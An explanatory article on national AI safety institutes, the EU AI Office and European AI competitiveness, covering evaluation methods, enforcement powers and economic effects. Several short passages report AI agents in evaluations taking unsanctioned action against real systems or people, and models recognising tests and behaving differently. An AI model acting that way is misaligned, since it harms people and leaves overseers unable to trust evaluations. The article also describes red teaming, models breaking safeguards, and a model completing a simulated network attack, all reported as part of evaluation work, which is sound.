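# National AI safety institutes and domestic competitiveness: the debate in the EU

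## What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a technical body inside a government that tests advanced AI models for serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and reports its findings to ministers, developers and other governments. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Canada, Singapore, France and others followed with similar bodies. In Europe, these institutes have become part of a wider dispute over whether oversight of AI weakens European technology companies.

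Most accounts credit Britain with the idea. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, as Araujo, Fort and Guest recount in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The government launched the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI safety there, and 11 countries agreed with the leading developers to collaborate on safety evaluations. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU committed to an international network of institutes. Germany signed in Seoul but did not found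 its own institute until 2026.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The trade association techUK noted in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) that the new name came with a stronger focus on security risks. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has apparently changed its name again. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners. That would fit a presidential order of September 2026 that told US agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

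### Frontier models and how to test them

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so it can lose that status as better models appear. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. They define the frontier by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk.

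An institute cannot always know how capable a model is before deciding whether to test it. The British institute has therefore used training computation as a rough proxy for capability, while acknowledging that this could miss some risky systems. Most companies that use AI fall far below the level of computation that would prompt testing, because they build their products on models trained by others.

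An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Governments need such tests because models learn their abilities from data, and nobody can identify those abilities by reading the code. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods in fairly full detail. The method that takes the fewest resources is an automated capability test, in which a model answers a large set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Such tests scale well but do not resemble real use, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

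In red teaming, by contrast, human experts try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards. They may work through the steps of a particular crime, or start from an open goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described work from before the Bletchley summit in which users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

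Tests of autonomous behaviour give the model software tools and a long task, then leave it to plan and act by itself. Human uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring how much the model would help someone who wanted to do harm.

Because the thorough methods take so long, the British institute has piloted testing in tiers. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks from start to report. If it finds something worrying, a round with more manual work follows and takes another one to two weeks. The most intensive round can take several weeks. These durations matter to arguments about burdens because even a few days' delay may matter to a developer close to a launch.

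One of the AI Security Institute's tests uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model, from the US developer Anthropic, was the first to finish the full attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

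The simulation was easier than a real network in that it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. It is fairly typical for an evaluation to report precisely how a model did on the test and to be much more cautious about what it could do in the real world.

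Pre-deployment testing means that an outside body runs such evaluations before the developer releases the model. Its main advantage is that it leaves time to repair a safeguard or prepare a defence before the public, including criminals, has the model. The British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the two institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

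However, a good result does not certify a model as safe, and the British institute considers the science too young for such certification. One difficulty is that models keep changing. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same Anthropic model solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. A pre-deployment result therefore strictly applies only to the version tested. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites detection accuracy of up to 80 percent.

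### Traits and functions

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". They found that all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

An AI safety institute is part of government, which gives it access to secret information. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a weapon requires detailed knowledge of the weapon, which private testers mostly cannot get. Being part of government also gives an institute some leverage over companies, which may fear that refusing a voluntary test will lead to a compulsory one. An institute is also a technical body. The British one had about two dozen researchers in early 2024. Now called the AI Security Institute, it lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

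The institute's safety mandate keeps its work narrow, while ministries and sector authorities remain in charge of AI policy as a whole. A non-regulatory institute cannot fine a developer, order it to change a model or block a release. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of these powers has been an advantage, because it spared the institutes much bureaucracy and kept them out of political fights over an economically important industry.

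They also identify three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research includes designing better evaluations and working on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work on standards turns such research into guidance for others. For example, the US institute drafted guidelines on managing the risk of misuse, and the Japanese institute matched Japan's AI guidelines for business to an American risk framework. Cooperation covers sharing findings with companies and other governments, and joint efforts such as the international scientific report on AI safety that came out of Bletchley.

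Evaluation is part of all three. A new test begins as research, may become a standard method if enough people adopt it, and gives governments a common way to discuss a model.

The definition is loose, though. It describes three institutions as they stood in 2024, and even those did rather different work. The British institute is much like a laboratory, designing its own tests and releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The Japanese institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations.

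### Regulators, standards bodies and auditors

Britain chose from the start not to give its institute a regulator's powers to apply binding rules and punish those who break them. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as "safe" and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one.

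A developer can therefore refuse to let the institute test its models. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give the institute their new models to test, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month. The institute cannot legally compel them and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

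A standards body writes technical rules that companies can choose to follow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes the usual process as industry-led and consensus-driven. The main committee for AI belongs to two private international organisations, ISO and IEC, in which national delegations have equal votes. They typically revise a standard every five years, a very long time in this field. A safety institute can publish a test without such consensus, and its measurements can support a later standard. The British institute said in October 2026 that it wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

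Standards are voluntary, but Fort notes that they can become binding once lawmakers refer to them in legislation. A method developed by an institute with no regulatory powers may therefore become a legal requirement.

In EU product law, a "market surveillance authority" is a national authority that checks whether products on the market, from toys to machinery and now AI systems, meet their legal requirements. It can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them. An AI safety institute instead examines what a model can do, and there may be no legal requirement to compare its findings with.

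Private auditors resemble AI safety institutes more closely. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's safety claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to confidential information. Such an auditor would examine the whole company, including its information security and how it decides on releases, whereas government institutes have mostly tested models.

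Auditors and institutes also differ in who funds them. Companies commonly pay the auditors who examine them, which creates the conflict of interest familiar from financial auditing. Taxpayers fund an institute, which removes that conflict, but an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access still has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the industry, and propose that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision. They say that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

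### The hard case of the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The Commission set it up in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Office has a unit for AI safety, treats the evaluation of general-purpose models as a core activity, has held technical talks with the US institute and represents the EU in the international network. By those measures it is an AI safety institute, but it also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The absence of enforcement powers is the trait that most clearly separates an institute from a regulator.

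Araujo and colleagues therefore place the Office alongside the first wave rather than in it. They call it the only body in the group whose actions connect explicitly to a regulatory process. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, excludes it for the same reason: its mandate is much broader and stronger than the others'.

This seems right but incomplete. It is more useful to describe the Office as a regulator that also does the work of a safety institute. Its testing and its enforcement can then be judged separately, at least in principle. In practice they may be harder to separate, because a developer that gives the Office's testers access to its model is also giving access to the organisation that enforces the law against it.

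The debate over competitiveness often overlooks the important distinction between safety institutes and regulation. Araujo and colleagues include among the criticisms of safety institutes the charge that a focus on safety harms innovation, and their European example is concern about the AI Act. That concern may be justified, but it is about a law. It does not carry over to an institute that cannot require developers to file documents or fine them for failing to, and whose tests they may refuse.

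An institute that works as a laboratory still places a burden on the companies it tests. They give up staff time and perhaps some weeks before a launch, and they have to trust another organisation with their trade secrets. Claims about this burden need their own evidence, because evidence about the burden of the AI Act does not measure it. Supporters of institutes, likewise, cannot credit them with the effects of the law. If a developer repairs a dangerous model because the AI Act obliges it to, that is evidence for the Act, and it supports the case for an institute only to the extent that the institute's testing helped to find the fault.

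## What "domestic competitiveness" means and how an institute could affect it

In arguments about AI safety institutes, people use "domestic competitiveness" to mean at least three things. Often they mean how domestic developers, the companies that build AI models and are based in the country or bloc, fare against foreign rivals. They may also mean the productivity of domestic deployers, the far more numerous organisations that use models others have built. In Europe, most of those models are foreign. Ministers sometimes mean the security and bargaining power of the state, which depend on whether a foreign government or company could cut off a technology the country needs, and on what the country could withhold in return.

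A policy can improve competitiveness in one of these senses and reduce it in another. In *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE discusses regulation and softer measures that would give European customers confidence in foreign technology. It considers them a good fit for a government that mainly wants technology to spread through the economy, but warns that on their own they will not increase the EU's presence in high-growth sectors. Having an institute test American models and publish the results is arguably one such measure. If the results are good, a German machine maker may adopt an American model sooner and become more productive. A French developer then loses a possible customer, and Germany depends a little more on an American supplier. Requiring public hospitals to buy European models would have roughly the opposite effects, at least while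 European models are weaker.

### The Draghi report and Krugman's objection

Much of the European debate takes its vocabulary from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who set out a plan for the EU economy in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). His main worry is productivity. He puts the gap in GDP per head between the EU and the United States at 34 percent, adjusted for prices, and attributes about 70 percent of it to lower productivity in Europe. He traces the difference in productivity largely to the technology sector, where only four of the world's top 50 companies are European.

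His plan covers developers, deployers and the state. He wants Europe to close the innovation gap with the United States and China, integrate AI into its existing industries, and rely less on imported digital technology so that other powers cannot coerce it. He recognises that such aims can conflict, though his example is clean energy. Chinese equipment may be the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it threatens the European firms that make such equipment. Cheap foreign AI models create much the same conflict between European deployers and developers.

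Draghi uses the word "competitiveness" somewhat inconsistently. Raza and Maukner (2026), in *Competitiveness in the age of geopolitics*, read him as placing productivity at the core of the concept. But the economist Jacques Pelkmans quotes him as writing that "raising competitiveness is necessary to reignite productivity and sustain growth". If competitiveness is productivity, it cannot also be what raises productivity. AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), which criticises the whole competitiveness frame, notes that Draghi treats American dominance in building large AI models as emblematic of Europe's deficiencies, which again ties the word to the position of developers.

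Thirty years earlier, the economist Paul Krugman had called competitiveness a "dangerous obsession" in *Competitiveness* (1994). He argued that countries do not compete as companies do, although most people assume that asking whether the United States is competitive is like asking whether General Motors is competitive in the minivan market. A country does not go out of business, as a company eventually does when it cannot sell its products. Trade also differs from a contest between two carmakers because one country's growth can raise demand for another's goods, as Raza and Maukner explain in their summary of his argument. Krugman thought productivity was crucial to living standards but depended mostly on domestic factors such as skills and research quality.

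His objection applies well to the claim that Europe loses whenever American AI improves, because a better American model is a better tool for European deployers. It applies less well to developers, since Mistral AI, the French model developer, could lose its customers to OpenAI and close. It also does not fully answer worries about the state. The gains from trade end if trade stops, so a government that fears losing access to a foreign model may reasonably pay for a domestic one that is somewhat worse.

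This last worry has become more prominent. Raza and Maukner trace it to the pandemic, the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and American pressure to loosen ties with China. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025), which set out its "Competitiveness Compass", places European competitiveness in "a world of great power rivalry". *The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness* replies to Krugman differently, arguing that policymakers never understood the term quite as he assumed and that the real danger is an obsession with costs. This is relevant to AI safety institutes because the usual complaint about them concerns costs. Raza and Maukner say regulatory costs help determine a country's prices, but they add that missing or badly aimed rules can make it harder for an industry to compete.

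### Europe's position at the end of 2026

Europe has few model developers, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes the EU among the jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The paper sets the frontier threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, a figure from a Californian law, and treats Mistral as a boundary case that outside estimates place below it. When the AI Act became law in 2024, the EU's threshold for extra duties was ten times lower, at 10^25. A model below the Californian threshold can therefore still come under the stricter European rules.

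Computing power is scarce too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants 15 percent by 2030. Europe would have to more than triple its current capacity to reach that share, because the rest of the world is also building. If world capacity only doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has now.

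The public money on offer is modest relative to that goal, and the private money has yet to be raised. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", or very large computing centres. It offered up to €10 billion in public funds and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors (The News International, *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race*, 2026). For comparison, Draghi found that EU companies spent €270 billion less on research and innovation than American companies in 2021.

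As for deployers, the October 2025 speech *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* put the share of European companies using AI at 13.5 percent. The share has very probably risen since. Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also pointed out that European firms lead the world market in industrial automation, which gives them a place to use AI.

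Labour costs show a similar split between software and manufacturing. Raza and Maukner, whose research was partly funded by Vienna's Chamber of Labour, calculated how much companies pay their workers for each unit of output. In information and communication, the sector that includes software, this cost rose by about 5 percent in the EU between 2010 and 2023 and fell by about 40 percent in the United States. In manufacturing, it fell by 2 percent in the EU between 2010 and 2024 and rose by 13 percent in the United States. They conclude that Europe has a real innovation gap in high-tech services but is in better condition overall than the public debate suggests.

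On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, said Europe had about 12 to 18 months to gain momentum if it wanted to be among the leaders in industrial AI. *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that he called Europe "far behind" in developing AI but thought it could still gain a great deal from using it. His warning is therefore mostly about deployers, although he also wants Europe to build some models of its own. This is narrower than some headlines suggested, such as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

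The period of 12 to 18 months is a judgement, and critics have questioned the envoy's independence. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reported that the Commission had assessed his conflicts of interest without publishing its method or findings. However, he does not treat all scrutiny as a burden. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), the things he lists that would speed up progress include both simpler rules and the certification of AI models, which requires somebody to test them.

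### Six routes from an institute to the economy

An institute could affect competitiveness through direct cost, delay, disclosure, trust, standards and access to models.

Direct cost is the staff time, computing and legal work that a test demands of the developer. Twenty weeks of an engineer's time is a serious burden for a company with fifty engineers but negligible for one with thousands. Testing can also go wrong. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

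When a launch is delayed, the developer loses some weeks of sales and deployers lose some weeks of use. European deployers also lose ground to American ones if the developer postpones only the European launch, but not if it postpones the launch everywhere.

Disclosure means that a developer shows an institute things the developer would rather keep secret, such as an unreleased model or the design of its safeguards. A leak would help the developer's rivals. Publishing a bad result may also drive customers away, which hurts the developer but benefits deployers who avoid a faulty product.

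An institute's tests could make firms trust AI more and be more willing to adopt it, if firms hear about the results and the tests cover something they care about. But an alarming report on one model may discourage firms from using other models that would have served them well.

Standards matter because a developer that sells in ten countries would rather pass one test than ten. An institute whose methods other governments accept could spare domestic developers repeated testing. But if the institute develops its methods mainly with the largest foreign laboratories, the resulting standard may suit only the way those laboratories work.

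Access to models mainly benefits the state by giving it early warning of dangerous capabilities. Most countries have little leverage to secure this access because, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they must govern models from companies that they cannot license or tax. The group around Aghion and Vestager wants willing EU countries to exploit the chokepoints Europe controls, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines, which chipmakers need to produce advanced chips. A capable institute might be another, smaller source of leverage if developers value its findings enough to want its attention.

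### The same law with and without an institute

The effect of an institute is the difference between an economy that has one and the same economy, under the same law, without it. Let Y stand for whatever is in dispute, such as the revenue of domestic developers or the share of firms using AI. The effect of an institute under the AI Act is then:

Y(law, institute) − Y(law, no institute)

Critics often have a different comparison in mind:

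Y(law, institute) − Y(no law, no institute)

The second difference includes all the effects of the AI Act. Suppose, using invented figures, that a European developer spends €2 million a year on documents the Act requires and €200,000 on helping an institute's testers. Closing the institute would save the developer €200,000, but it would still have to produce the documents.

The confusion is understandable, because a company that deals with the AI Office in both its roles may see them as a single burden. Complaints about regulation also tend to be general. Draghi writes that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge. Those firms face tax, labour, environmental and data protection rules, and hardly any of them will ever deal with an AI safety institute.

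Sometimes, however, an institute causes costs that seem to come from the law. Suppose the law requires developers to assess severe risks, but no official can distinguish a serious assessment from a superficial one. A developer can then satisfy the law with a few vague pages. Once an institute supplies the regulator with people who can tell the difference, the developer has to run real tests. The law required an assessment from the beginning, but the developer would not have paid for those tests without the institute. The extra cost is therefore an effect of the institute, and so is any reduction in accidents from the better assessment.

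This can happen only if a regulator acts on what the institute finds. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its own findings. An institute may also have the opposite effect and make the law cheaper to obey. If it publishes a clear test method, developers no longer have to pay lawyers to guess what the law requires.

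Because the law and the institute interact in this way, findings from one country may not hold in another. Britain has no law comparable to the AI Act, so a study of its institute would estimate Y(no law, institute) − Y(no law, no institute). An institute that costs British developers almost nothing might cost European ones much more by causing dormant duties to be enforced, or save them money by clarifying the Act. The effect also depends on what would replace the institute. A regulator without one might hire private contractors to do the same tests, in which case abolishing the institute would change little for developers.

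### Four test cases

If an American laboratory lets a European body test its next model, the laboratory bears the direct cost, so European developers lose nothing against it and may gain slightly. European deployers gain if the tests expose a fault, but lose if the laboratory responds by launching later in Europe. The state gains early knowledge of the model. This assumes that the laboratory cooperates, and the British institute's recent difficulties with OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it may not. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament question more broadly how far Europe can shape AI when most leading developers are elsewhere.

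A European developer above the EU's compute threshold is in a less comfortable position. It must meet the Act's extra duties whether or not an institute exists, and any testing and disclosure the institute asks for would add work and delay. Its American rivals have the same duties for the models they sell in Europe, but they can spread the cost over far larger revenues. Outside Europe, the comparison depends on whether the rules affect the model itself or only its paperwork. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Some think a company can sell one model everywhere and supply the full documents only in Europe. Others think the safety measures in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, apply to the model itself, so developers that sign it will follow them worldwide. If the second group is right, American developers that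 sign the Code will bear much of the burden in other markets too. The European developer might also use a good test result to win cautious customers. The overall effect could therefore be positive or negative, but the critics' argument is most plausible for this kind of developer.

A start-up below the threshold will probably never deal with the institute's testers. It may have good reason to dislike the AI Act, for instance if it sells software for hiring staff, which the Act treats as high-risk, but closing the institute would not remove that reason. The institute can still affect the start-up indirectly. If the start-up builds its product on an American model, any delay or fix to that model that results from the institute's tests also affects the start-up. A start-up considering training a much larger model may also decide to stay below the threshold. That decision is an effect of the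 institute only if the start-up would have trained the larger model under the same law without the tests.

Finally, imagine a bank choosing between two American models and a French one to help its staff answer customers. The bank is a deployer, and financial supervisors already expect it to justify its choice. Published evaluations could save it some work, especially if they show how easily an outsider can break each model's safeguards. Results on biological weapons would help it much less. If an American model gets the best result and the bank buys it, the institute will have made a European deployer more productive, taken a sale from a European developer and perhaps deepened Europe's dependence on American technology. Whether that outcome is good or bad for "competitiveness" depends on which of the three senses is meant.

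### What data would show an effect

One way to measure the burden on developers is to compare companies just above a compute threshold with companies just below it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. These companies should be similar in most other respects, so a sudden difference in their hiring, investment or launches would suggest that the threshold caused it. A simple comparison would measure the combined effect of the Act and the institute. To isolate the institute's effect, a researcher would have to check whether the gap widened after testing began while the law stayed the same. Companies may also deliberately limit their computation to stay just below the threshold, which would distort the comparison, and Europe has so few developers near it that one company's bad year could decide the result.

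A researcher could also record when each model became available in the United States, Britain and the EU, and check whether the European lag grew after a European body began testing. A longer lag would not by itself show that the institute caused the delay, because data protection law and competition law can also hold up a European launch. This method would also miss a delay that a developer imposes on all countries at once. To detect that, the researcher would need to compare how long tested and untested models from the same developer took to get from the end of training to release, and account for the likelihood that institutes choose the most capable models to test.

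The EU comes closest to allowing the comparison set out above, because all member states are under the AI Act but only some have founded institutes, and at different times. A study could track firms' use of AI in Germany before and after its institute began work in 2026, and compare it with the trend in similar countries without one. Any difference would probably understate the institute's effect, since firms in those countries can read the German evaluations just as easily.

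Some questions can be studied with simpler methods. Developers could log the hours they spend on each request from an institute separately from those they spend on duties under the Act. To study trust, researchers could give evaluation reports to a random half of a group of purchasing managers and compare what the two halves buy. The state's security is harder to measure, but a government could at least record how many days before a release it learned of a dangerous capability and what it did in that time.

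## The European Commission's AI Office, which both tests and enforces

The AI Office has no legal existence of its own. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. When the Office demands documents from a company, it uses the powers of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and runs much of the EU's industrial policy. Unlike data protection authorities, which EU law requires to be independent of their governments, the AI Office is not independent of the Commission.

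The Office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's page *European AI Office*. Two units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", handle most of the work on the AI Act. The other four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and AI in health care. The Office's tasks include helping companies adopt AI and encouraging innovation "to enhance the EU's competitiveness and economic growth".

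The AI Office may one day have to investigate Mistral, but it is also responsible for helping companies like Mistral grow. This could make it too lenient with European developers, or at least allow American companies to allege that it is. But it could also help, because officials who work with European firms every day probably have a better idea of how much work a demand for documents creates for them.

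The AI Safety unit is the part of the Office that most resembles an AI safety institute. The Office's technical tasks include developing benchmarks and other methods for evaluating general-purpose models, deciding which models pose systemic risk, and testing models during investigations. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission's work. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

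### Staff and hiring

Published staff figures for 2026 seem to conflict. In June, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit. At the end of July, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office had 145, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the compliance team. Two days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, had reported 36 people in the "evaluation unit". No unit has that name, so Stan almost certainly meant the safety unit. The gaps between 36, 38 and more than 40 are small enough to come from staff turnover or different ways of counting temporary staff.

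In the same week's news, the number 38 also referred to the additional enforcement posts that the Commission had proposed. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that these staff would begin monitoring AI companies, but Soares reported that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Together the safety and compliance teams have 72 people, about half of the Office's staff. Some of them must deal with other parts of the Act, such as its list of prohibited uses. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

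The Office has found it hard to recruit. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. That is good pay in most of Europe, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

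The Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance its staff across the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is a political preference that no written rule requires. The pool of candidates is small to begin with. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said sought-after European specialists often move to the United States for the money or settle in places such as London and Paris. At least two of the Office's staff left for the British institute in 2025.

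Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has since filled it. Pay and nationality rules will be harder to fix, but the Office can partly get around them because the law allows it to appoint outside experts to run evaluations.

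### Which models the strictest rules cover

A "provider" under the AI Act is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The law exempts providers of many open-source models from the first two duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

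The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore afford to reach the threshold, although the leading developers now use far more computation.

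A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as subject to the stricter duties if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack. The provider does the testing itself or hires someone to do it. The Act does not require it to give the AI Office a model to test before launch.

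### The Code of Practice

Because these duties are broad, the voluntary Code of Practice turns them into more specific commitments. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signatories of the safety and security chapter promise, among other things, to give the Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market.

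Transformer counted 27 signatories in mid-September 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes signing the Code as creating a presumption of compliance. It may work that way in practice, but the Act only lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and reserves a legal presumption for formal European standards.

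The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, in proportion to their size. It may also excuse them from some of the reporting, and they can ask the Office for help arranging outside evaluations. This could help a start-up that has just crossed the threshold a good deal, since it may have to take an engineer off the product to write one more report.

### From a request to a fine

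The Commission may open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that builds on the model. It may also act on an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel and a statement of reasons (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

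Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so only if the documents were not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk that could affect the EU as a whole. The Office is less free in this respect than the British institute, which may test any model whose developer agrees, though the Office can also ask for voluntary access.

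Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving false information or refusing access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15 percent. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would rarely impose the maximum on a company that small, but a European start-up's lawyers will still take it into account.

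The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026 that amended the AI Act to simplify it, left this sequence in place and changed little for developers of frontier models. It delayed the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, until December 2027, and the European Commission's page *AI Act* lists a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The Office may now also help national authorities set up joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. Small firms usually enter sandboxes free of charge, and they avoid fines under the Act if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

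### One imagined case

Suppose a company called Alder sells a model in the EU that it trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. Several hospitals report cyberattacks by criminals who seem to have used the model. The Office sends Alder a request under Article 91 for all its tests of the model's hacking ability, and Alder replies with a four-page summary. The British institute could have made the same request, but Alder could have ignored it without penalty.

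The Office decides that the summary is not enough, consults the AI Board and orders Alder to give it access to the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the order to specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. It allows the order to cover source code, the computers that run the model, and its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The order can extend to every level of access that Alder's own employees have. The Office can also make Alder switch off any logs of the testers' activity. An institute without such powers gets only the access Alder agrees to, which may be no more than a paying customer has.

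The Office is short of staff, so it appoints an outside laboratory to do the tests. Before doing so, it must review the laboratory's ownership and its contracts with Alder and other developers over at least the previous 12 months. Alder objects that the laboratory recently worked for a competitor. The Office must consider the objection, but it only has to dismiss the laboratory if Alder clearly proves that the laboratory is not independent.

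The testers remove the model's safeguards and have it attack a simulated hospital network, which it takes over in seven of ten attempts. An institute's staff could run this test just as well with the same access.

Alder now offers to add stricter safeguards, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order temporary measures on preliminary evidence of a breach, including keeping the model off the market, without waiting for a full investigation. An institute could warn the hospitals and publish its results, hoping that bad publicity would persuade Alder to act.

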